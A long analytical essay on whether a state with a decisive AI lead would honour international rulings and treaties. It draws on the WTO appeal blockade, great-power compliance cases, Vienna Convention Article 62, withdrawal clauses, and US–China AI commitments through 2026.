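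Suppose a government gains 3 units a year from an illegal tariff and would lose 4 a year from authorised retaliation. With a working Appellate Body, it could gain 3 a year while the case lasted, but would then do better to drop the tariff. If the Appellate Body has no members to hear an appeal, the government can appeal and keep gaining 3 a year indefinitely, unless other states retaliate without authorisation.

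On 30 January 2026, a WTO panel ruled that the United States had broken several trade agreements by giving extra clean energy tax credits to projects that used American materials (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is non-functional. At a meeting on 24 February, it also blocked a proposal to fill the body's vacancies, for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

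The Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal director has counted 25 such appeals since 2019, four of them in the past year. The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* gives 32 by April 2025, possibly because it includes appeals already pending when the court closed. Other members have also made such appeals, including Indonesia, against a ruling on its nickel exports, and the European Union, in a case that Russia had brought.

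By November 2026, 132 members supported the proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. According to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States blocked it for the 102nd time and said it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating new rights or obligations. In April, USTR had said members would first need to consider whether a reformed system was possible.

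### The substitute and the costs to the United States

In 2020 a group of WTO members agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Under their Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), a random draw selects arbitrators from a pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in 2026 brought the group to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The group includes the European Union, Japan, Brazil and China. In July 2025 MPIA arbitrators ruled against China in a dispute with the EU over patent lawsuits, and China stayed in the arrangement.

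The United States and India remain outside the MPIA, so their cases can still end in an appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* describes American objections that the MPIA repeats the Appellate Body's judicial overreach, and India's view that an agreement among only willing members undermines decisions by consensus. The MPIA therefore protects its members from each other but does little to protect them from the United States.

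The American blockade also hurts the United States when it wins a case, because the losing government can appeal to an Appellate Body that has no judges. The United States has brought 124 complaints, more than any other WTO member. In 2023 a panel ruled that China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods were unlawful, and China appealed the next month. The United States gave up some ability to enforce the rules against others in return for more freedom to break them, which suits a state that can put pressure on others by itself.

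Other members can still impose modest costs on the United States. According to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, the EU got permission in late 2025 to retaliate over American duties on Spanish olives. This was possible because the United States had not appealed the panel rulings. USTR thanked the arbitrators but disputed their decision to calculate the harm to Spain alone, when the whole EU had brought the case.

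Brazil faces a harder task with its complaint about new American tariffs. In November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. Brazil can insist on one at the next meeting, but Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA bloqueiam pedido do Brasil para instalar painel na OMC* says the case is unlikely to have much practical effect because the Appellate Body is paralysed.

The WTO dispute system survives. By October 2026, members had brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many losing governments choose not to appeal, and IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels still treat the Appellate Body's rulings as authoritative. Smaller trading states still use WTO law with each other because they need it.

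### Do great powers ever comply?

Just before the South China Sea ruling, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that China would ignore it, as great powers always did. He claimed that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it believed the ruling infringed its sovereignty or national security. For example, when the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, the United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. AMTI (2016) points out that states in general do comply with most international rulings, though to varying extents.

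Russia partly complied in the *Arctic Sunrise* case. In September 2013 it seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and the 30 people on it after a protest at a Russian oil platform. The Netherlands, where the ship was registered, began arbitration under the same procedure the Philippines used. Russia refused to take part. In November the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered it to release the ship and crew in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia did not accept the order, but a domestic amnesty freed the crew that December, and the ship left in 2014. The arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. In 2019 Russia agreed to pay €2.7 million to settle the case, without accepting the arbitrators' jurisdiction.

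Britain changed its position on the Chagos Islands more slowly. It had separated them from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritius became independent, and let the United States build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In 2015 arbitrators ruled that Britain had broken the law of the sea by declaring a marine reserve around the islands. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. Britain rejected this non-binding opinion, but began talks in 2022 and signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand over sovereignty. Under the treaty, Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years and pay Mauritius an average of about £101 million a year.

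The British government said that further legal rulings could threaten the operation of the base, which suggests that court opinions mattered because other states and international bodies might have acted on them. But a more powerful ally could still obstruct the treaty. After President Trump attacked it in January 2026, the government postponed a debate on the bill needed to ratify it.

The United States has also obeyed WTO rulings when defying them became expensive. In 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against President George W. Bush's steel tariffs, and the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, including products from politically important states. Bush removed the tariffs within a month. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, the United States paid Brazil about $147 million a year from 2010 not to retaliate, and settled the case with a further $300 million in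 2014. St. James's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* lists the cotton ruling among those Washington thinks went too far.

The United States has complied only partly with other rulings. In 2019 the Commerce Department revoked its duties on Korean washing machines after a WTO ruling against the duties, but USTR still reports that other parts of that ruling await action. USTR also reports regularly on a 2001 ruling on Japanese steel. In April 2026 it said, as it had for years, that the administration would confer with Congress about the remaining changes.

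Allison's claim is therefore too broad if it means that rulings never change what great powers do. It is more convincing for rulings that threaten something those powers consider vital. Russia kept its oil platform, and the treaty Britain signed would preserve the base. Bush gave up tariffs he wanted, but the EU could exclude American goods from its large market.

### How much a ruling would restrain a leading state

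A tribunal can settle whether a state has breached an obligation, which makes it easier for other states to act together. The compliance condition assumes that those states already agree on whether there was a breach, so a ruling can bring L, the value of what they withdraw, closer to what it would be if they did agree. But a ruling does not give other states anything more to withdraw, so it would have little effect on a state with a decisive AI lead unless that state's own courts, officials or voters acted on it.

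China and the United States were able to refuse binding rulings even though they still needed other states. Critics of either power could have imposed much harsher penalties, but they had other interests to protect, such as trade with China or American military support. A state with a decisive AI lead would find it easier to refuse. An AI treaty with compulsory arbitration might expose a breach by such a state, but we should not expect the ruling to end the breach.

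Yet neither power left its treaty. China still uses the Law of the Sea Convention to claim zones off its own coast, and holds contracts to explore the international seabed. It also still argues its case in legal terms, as in *Rules and Disarray* (Zheng, 2026), Nanjing University's ten-year assessment of the award. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from 66 international organisations, but the WTO was not among them, and American officials still attend its meetings and file reports.

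This resembles the pattern Krisch found in dominant states, which use the law where it helps them. A leading state might likewise stay in an AI treaty but disregard the parts that limit it. Its membership could still have some value, because its officials would keep working with the treaty and a later government could return to compliance without negotiating a new one. But other states should not treat continued membership, or a detailed legal defence of a breach, as evidence that the leading state will accept a ruling against it.

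## Whether an AI breakthrough would be a legal ground for leaving a treaty

China and the United States defied treaty tribunals but stayed in the treaties. A state with a decisive AI lead might instead leave a treaty and claim that the law allows it. If the treaty has no exit clause and the other parties refuse to release the state, its most likely argument is that AI has changed the world too much for the treaty to still apply.

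Under the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing as they are", a treaty binds only while the circumstances behind it last. Almost any government could use this as an excuse, since circumstances always change. The states that negotiated the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in the late 1960s kept the doctrine but limited it in Article 62 to a fundamental change of circumstances.

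### The tests in Article 62

A state that relies on Article 62 has to show that circumstances have changed fundamentally since the parties made the treaty, and that they did not foresee the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. For example, a state might promise to supply all of a neighbour's drinking water, which takes a tenth of a river's flow. If the river shrank to a tenth of its size, keeping the promise would take the whole river, and the state could plausibly claim that its obligation had been transformed.

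Even a state that passes every test cannot use Article 62 to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, so an AI lead would never be a ground for reopening a border agreement. The state also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, or of any other international obligation it owes to another party to the treaty.

A state with a good claim may leave or suspend the treaty, but it must follow the procedure in Articles 65 to 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. After 12 months without one, either side can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. The state may withdraw its notice at any time before it takes effect.

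The United States and China, the two states most likely to gain a decisive AI lead, have not accepted conciliation under the Vienna Convention. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it, and China joined in 1997 with a reservation to the article on conciliation. Both still have to follow customary law, which largely matches Article 62.

### Claims that reached a court

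The International Court of Justice first examined Article 62 closely in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973). In 1961 Britain had recognised a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland. In return, Iceland had agreed that either country could ask the Court to settle a dispute over any further extension. Ten years later, Iceland announced that it would extend the zone, and soon settled on 50 miles. When Britain sued, Iceland refused to appear. It wrote that growing exploitation of its fish had changed the circumstances and threatened its vital interests.

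The judges held that a change of circumstances can justify leaving a treaty only if it makes an obligation so much more burdensome that performing it becomes essentially different from what the state agreed to. Better fishing methods might matter to how far Iceland's zone should reach, but they did not make it any harder for Iceland to go to court. The judges added that Iceland had already received the benefits it was promised, so it would be particularly inadmissible to let it drop the obligations it had accepted in return. A state that used an AI treaty to hold its rivals back while it overtook them, and then tried to leave, would face the same objection.

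Hungary made broader complaints in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, but suspended work in 1989 after intense criticism at home. In May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end six days later. It argued that communism had fallen, the project had become less profitable, and environmental knowledge and law had advanced.

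The Court rejected all of these arguments. It found that political conditions were not closely enough connected to a treaty about electricity, floods and navigation, and that profits had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that let the parties take account of it. The Court also found that Hungary's six days' notice was premature and that Hungary had damaged its right to leave by breaking the treaty first. Czechoslovakia had also broken the treaty, by diverting at least 80 per cent of the river's water, but the Court held that breaches by both sides did not end it.

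The European Court of Justice accepted a claim of changed circumstances in the *Racke* case of 1998. In November 1991, as war broke Yugoslavia apart, the European Community had suspended the trade concessions in its agreement with the country. Racke, a German company that imported Yugoslav wine, had to pay a higher duty and argued that the suspension was unlawful. The court upheld the suspension because peace in Yugoslavia had been an essential condition of the agreement. It also held that the detailed procedure in Article 65 was not customary law, although both sides in Hungary's case had agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflected custom.

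In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the international lawyer Robert Kolb writes that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention took effect in 1980. *Racke* comes close to an exception, but the judges asked only whether the Community had made a manifest error, and were reviewing a decision by institutions of their own legal system. A leading state might get similarly lenient treatment from its own courts.

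### How governments have used the argument

Russia made an early claim of this kind about a new military technology. After the Crimean War, the 1856 Treaty of Paris banned Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping war fleets or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. In October 1870, while France was losing a war with Prussia, Russia announced that it would no longer observe the ban. It accused other states of breaking the treaty and said that the invention of ironclad warships, which the parties had not contemplated in 1856, had made its position more dangerous. Britain objected but was unwilling to fight without France. In January 1871 the powers met in London and declared, with Russia's agreement, that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the others, and in March they consented to lifting the ban.

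The United States used the argument from changed circumstances in August 1941, while it was still neutral in the Second World War. A 1930 safety convention limited how heavily merchant ships could be loaded, and the government wanted each ship to carry more. Francis Biddle, the acting attorney general, advised that the convention had assumed peacetime trade and that the war had destroyed this assumption. President Roosevelt then suspended the convention. The lawyer Herbert Briggs criticised the decision because the United States had not sought the other parties' agreement. But many of them were at war or under occupation, and Britain needed the cargo.

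Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty in July 2025 met more resistance. Russia, which never joined the treaty, had used antipersonnel mines widely since its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry as arguing that such circumstances "could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined and that the treaty now restricted its right to defend itself. The suspension bill said that Ukraine had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

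Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), object that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", so Ukraine joined knowing that it might one day be at war. A party may withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. They also argue that Article 62 does not cover wars, because Article 73 leaves the outbreak of hostilities outside the Vienna Convention. Ukraine could still rely on customary law, however, which weakens this last argument.

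Kolb is more sympathetic to Ukraine. He points out that Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, not changes that they could have foreseen, and thinks Ukraine may have consented on the assumption that it would not face an enemy free to use mines. But he concludes that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty immediately by itself. The other parties had no means of making Ukraine comply, but they rejected the suspension. According to *States Parties Affirm*, by the charity Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), their December 2025 meeting concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine still had to comply.

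### An arms treaty that does not mention AI

Suppose that in 2010 two rivals signed a treaty with no exit clause, limiting each to 1,000 long-range missiles. Each expected 100 of its 1,000 missiles to survive a surprise attack, and thought that was enough to deter one. In 2030 one of them develops AI that can find the other's launchers, so that only 10 of the other's missiles would survive.

The state with the new AI wants to leave the treaty and build more missiles. It could reasonably argue that the change was fundamental, that nobody foresaw it in 2010, and that both states had agreed because their forces were roughly balanced. But its obligation is still to keep no more than 1,000 missiles, which is no harder than it was in 2010. Its new power only increases g, what it could gain by breaking the treaty.

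The leading state might reply that giving up such a large gain is a heavy burden. If courts accepted this, any limit would lapse as soon as a state could profit enough from breaking it, which is when the other parties need it most. The International Court of Justice also did not accept the reduced profitability of Hungary's project as a ground for ending its treaty.

The leading state's rival has a stronger legal case for leaving the treaty. With 1,000 missiles, it can now expect only ten to survive an attack, and it would need 10,000 to expect 100 to survive. The treaty's cap used to allow it a secure deterrent but no longer does. The rival could cite the Fisheries case, in which the judges referred to the traditional view that fundamental changes are those that imperil a party's existence or vital development. A court might still reject the claim, because the rival's obligation also has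 not changed, only its consequences. The rival's case would be stronger if the treaty stated that its purpose was to preserve deterrence on both sides.

Article 62 therefore gives a state that has pulled ahead in AI weak grounds for leaving a treaty. It might even let the state that has fallen behind escape a limit that the leader wants to keep.

### A treaty signed in expectation of a breakthrough

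Suppose that in 2027 several states cap each training run at 5 units of computing power because they fear that a larger run could give one of them a decisive lead. Three years later, one party concludes that it could gain such a lead with a run of 100 units. It cannot claim that nobody foresaw this possibility, because the parties signed the treaty to prevent such a lead. Any article that let the parties adjust the cap as technology improved would also count against its claim, as similar articles counted against Hungary's.

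The parties may have foreseen one kind of breakthrough but not another. Suppose they expected progress to come from more computing power, but one of them discovers a method that achieves with 5 units what used to take 500. That state has no need to leave the treaty. A rival without the method might need 500 units to catch up, which the treaty's cap on computing power prohibits. The rival could argue that a cap meant to limit everyone now limited only the states that were behind. The drafters could block this argument by recording that they expected breakthroughs of every kind, but this would also weaken the claim of any party left vulnerable by a breakthrough.

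Finke thinks one likely case for Article 62 would be a state outside an AI treaty gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the treaty's members. Here too, the states making the claim would be those in danger of falling behind. But his proposal includes a withdrawal clause for such a case, so parties that adopted it could hardly say later that they had not foreseen the danger.

A state cannot invoke Article 62 on the basis of a lead it gained by cheating. If it had secretly trained a model with 100 units, or pulled ahead by unlawfully sabotaging another party's data centers, the change in circumstances would result from its own breach. The other parties could respond under Article 60, which deals with serious breaches. A breach of a treaty on arms or AI might radically change every party's position, in which case each could suspend its own obligations. But they would first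 have to discover the cheating. The leading state might also admit to a breach but claim that its lead came from a separate, lawful discovery, which outsiders would have trouble disproving.

### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

A leading state could leave a treaty much more easily if it contained a withdrawal clause. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article XV of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, used almost the same words. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. It does not have to show that nobody foresaw them or that its obligations have changed.

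| Treaty | Condition for leaving | Notice | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No reason needed, but not before the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993 but reversed it, then announced its exit in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | The United States left in June 2002 |
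| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | A full explanation; no exit during a war | 6 months | Five states left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No reason needed, but not in the first three years | 1 year | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Extraordinary events; no exit during a war | 1 year | None |

A state's own AI breakthrough would hardly jeopardise its supreme interests, but the state could easily find another reason to leave a treaty. When President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, he said that it hindered the United States from defending itself against missiles launched by terrorists or rogue states. He did not cite a threat from Russia, the other party. A leading state could similarly claim that a cap on training runs stopped it from defending itself against criminals or small states with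 dangerous AI.

Other parties sometimes dispute an exit. Many members of the NPT do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States accuses North Korea of violating the treaty. The country has tested six nuclear weapons since announcing its withdrawal.

Drafters could make an exit less useful to a leading state. *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, published alongside a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, keeps the language about extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. A state that wanted to leave to build such AI would therefore gain nothing by withdrawing lawfully.

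### How much notice should a state give?

A notice period gives other parties time to respond, and it may give the departing state time to change its mind. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that a right to leave encourages states to join, while a long notice period discourages sudden, opportunistic exits. President Trump announced the United States' first exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement allowed no withdrawal in its first three years and required 12 months' notice (Huikuri 2023). The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost, and his successor rejoined within four months.

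This delay could help with the type-shift problem, since voters might be able to replace a new government before its decision to leave took effect. But AI could advance a long way in the meantime, and states might refuse to join a treaty that took years to leave.

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI treaty. He imagines that a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build the facilities. The members would want to be free of the limit before that state finished building. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause. He leaves the conditions for relaxing the limits to a new organisation and the parties' later agreement.

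Four months' notice would be short by the standards of existing treaties. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed exit provisions in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke calculates that four months falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 of the agreements they studied, so roughly seven in ten required more.

Finke's reasoning concerns an outsider that is catching up, but a leading state inside the treaty could use the same clause. Suppose it secretly plans a much larger training run and gives notice on the day it starts building the data center. If it can build in four months and a rival that starts the same day needs 12, the leading state can begin training eight months earlier. With 12 months' notice, they could start together. But if an outsider could catch up in four months, a member that had to wait 12 might break the treaty. A shorter notice period therefore suits a treaty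 whose members fear outsiders more than each other.

### What a legal ground is worth to a state nobody can stop

States with weak legal grounds have often got what they wanted. Russia won the right to keep a fleet on the Black Sea. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats from its 50-mile zone, but Iceland went on to claim 200 miles. Its patrol boats cut British nets, it threatened to close a NATO base, and in 1976 Britain gave in. Hungary never built its dam at Nagymaros. None of these states had anything like a decisive lead, and Iceland was far weaker than Britain. However, these cases may understate how much the law matters, because governments that stayed in a treaty after their lawyers advised against leaving attract much less attention.

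If other states could not punish a leading state, a legal ground for leaving a treaty would matter mostly within that state. Officials who would refuse to help their government break a treaty have much less reason to object when it leaves lawfully. A withdrawal clause could therefore reduce D, the domestic loss from abandoning the commitment, to almost nothing once the notice period ended. After Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued because he had not asked for Congress's approval. A judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the United States had left.

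Article 62 would be less useful to a leading state's government. Its lawyers could probably write an opinion claiming that AI had changed everything, and some officials would accept it. Others could point out that the state's obligations were the same as before and that the parties had foreseen the breakthrough. They would have a better argument if the AI treaty had no withdrawal clause, but many governments might refuse to sign such a treaty.

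A legislature could still place some limits on the executive's power to leave a treaty that has a withdrawal clause. In December 2023 Congress prohibited the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A similar law could cover an AI treaty, but no president has yet tested whether the courts would enforce the NATO law.

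## How the United States and China have treated AI commitments since 2023

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so neither the United States nor China has had a chance to break or leave one. Since 2023 they have dealt with AI mostly through political commitments. Their record is better evidence of which limits they would accept than of whether they would keep them. The only treaty in the table below is the Council of Europe convention, and neither state is a party to it.

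| Date | Agreement or understanding | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Hague call to action on military AI | Joined | Joined |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joined | Joined |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Proposed it | Declined |
| Mar and July 2024 | Two UN resolutions on civilian AI | Joined both | Joined both |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | Joined | Declined |
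| Sept 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI | Joined | Declined |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Nov 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Agreed in writing | Agreed in writing |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit declaration | Declined | Joined |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Let the resolution pass, later opposed the panel | Supported both |
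| Feb 2026 | A Coruña document on military AI | Declined | Declined |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Joined | Joined |
| Sept 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in writing | Agreed in writing |
| Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on supply chains | Led it | Not a signatory |
| Nov 2026 | Human control of military decisions | Stated orally | Absent from its written account |

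### Declarations at the AI summits

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together, but the declaration set no tasks or deadlines, so it is hard to see how a signatory could have broken it. The next day a smaller group of countries, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies to test new models for dangerous capabilities.

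At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining the point at which a model's risks would become severe. This agreement came closer to a limit that someone could check. China attended but did not sign, although the Chinese company now called Z.ai joined 15 other companies in separate safety pledges.

The two governments swapped positions at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to eWeek's *US and UK Decline 'Inclusive and Sustainable' Paris AI Summit Declaration*, China was among about 60 countries that supported a non-binding pledge to make AI open, safe and sustainable, while the United States declined. Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation and warned against working with authoritarian governments. Britain also declined, so President Trump's dislike of such pledges cannot explain every refusal.

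A year later, the United States and China were among the 88 countries and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States was apparently willing to sign a declaration as long as it created no authority over American companies.

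### Military AI and nuclear weapons

A separate series of summits deals with military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both joined about 60 countries in a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China both declined. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries would.

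The United States proposed a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. Endorsing states would review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaved unexpectedly. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not. The first draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that provision before opening the declaration to other states.

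In May 2024, American officials publicly urged China to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over such decisions, and both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this. The Seoul blueprint that China had declined two months earlier contained a similar principle, so China probably declined it for other reasons.

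The Lima statement probably required little of either country, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also did not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might follow the AI's recommendation, and a human would still have made the decision.

China has said since 2018 that it favors banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. They must, among other things, be impossible for a human to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and keep learning in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would leave China free to build almost any autonomous weapon it wanted. The United States has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons under presidents of both parties. It voted for UN resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024, then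 against one in November 2025.

### A treaty signed but not ratified

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it on the first day, but has not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

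An American signature still has a small legal effect. Under customary law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not ratify. But this convention would hardly limit a state with a decisive AI lead even if that state ratified it, because national defence is outside its scope and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

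### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. The United States led one in March on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led one in July on helping poorer countries use AI. Neither resolution was binding or covered military AI.

The United States and China later disagreed over a scientific panel on AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first full meeting was set for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026 it appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with China in favor and the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach, although it can only assess evidence and cannot regulate. At the UN on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for AI.

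China says it wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Both proposals stress equal rights to develop AI and help for poorer countries, but neither would cap what Chinese companies can build. UN bodies also tend to work by consensus, so China could block rules it disliked. Its support for the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit on its own AI.

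### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but no second round while Biden was president. When Trump visited Beijing in 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists at Stanford, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure how promising such channels were.

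Four months passed before the two governments agreed on any details. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) adds that Chinese state media mentioned talks on AI but gave no specifics. *Trump welcomes Xi to Washington with lavish praise* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that just before Xi arrived, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

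The leaders nevertheless approved a dialogue and an incident channel that week. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) promises the same things, but calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Trump claimed that Xi liked the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim.

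In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious plan. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But the incident channel was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials still relied mostly on direct contact with each other.

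The channel could eventually provide some evidence about compliance. A government risks little by warning a rival about criminals who have stolen an AI model. Admitting that one of its own companies has lost control of an AI system would be much riskier, because it might reveal what the system could do and strengthen demands for limits. A government that reported such an incident would be keeping a promise it had reason to break. Even a state with a decisive lead might want to keep the channel open to receive warnings about other states' systems.

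### Partners, rivals and the APEC summit

On 15 November the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, a political commitment to protect AI supply chains. The signatories will set up working groups and cooperate to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" by others, according to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Dutch support would be especially useful because of ASML's chipmaking machines.

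Here the United States made commitments to states whose help it needs, and those commitments do not limit how powerful its own AI becomes. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded on 16 November by criticizing closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reports. The same day, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

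Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his speech to the other leaders, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

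Trump was more open to AI rules agreed with China alone. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

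### An understanding that nobody wrote down

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

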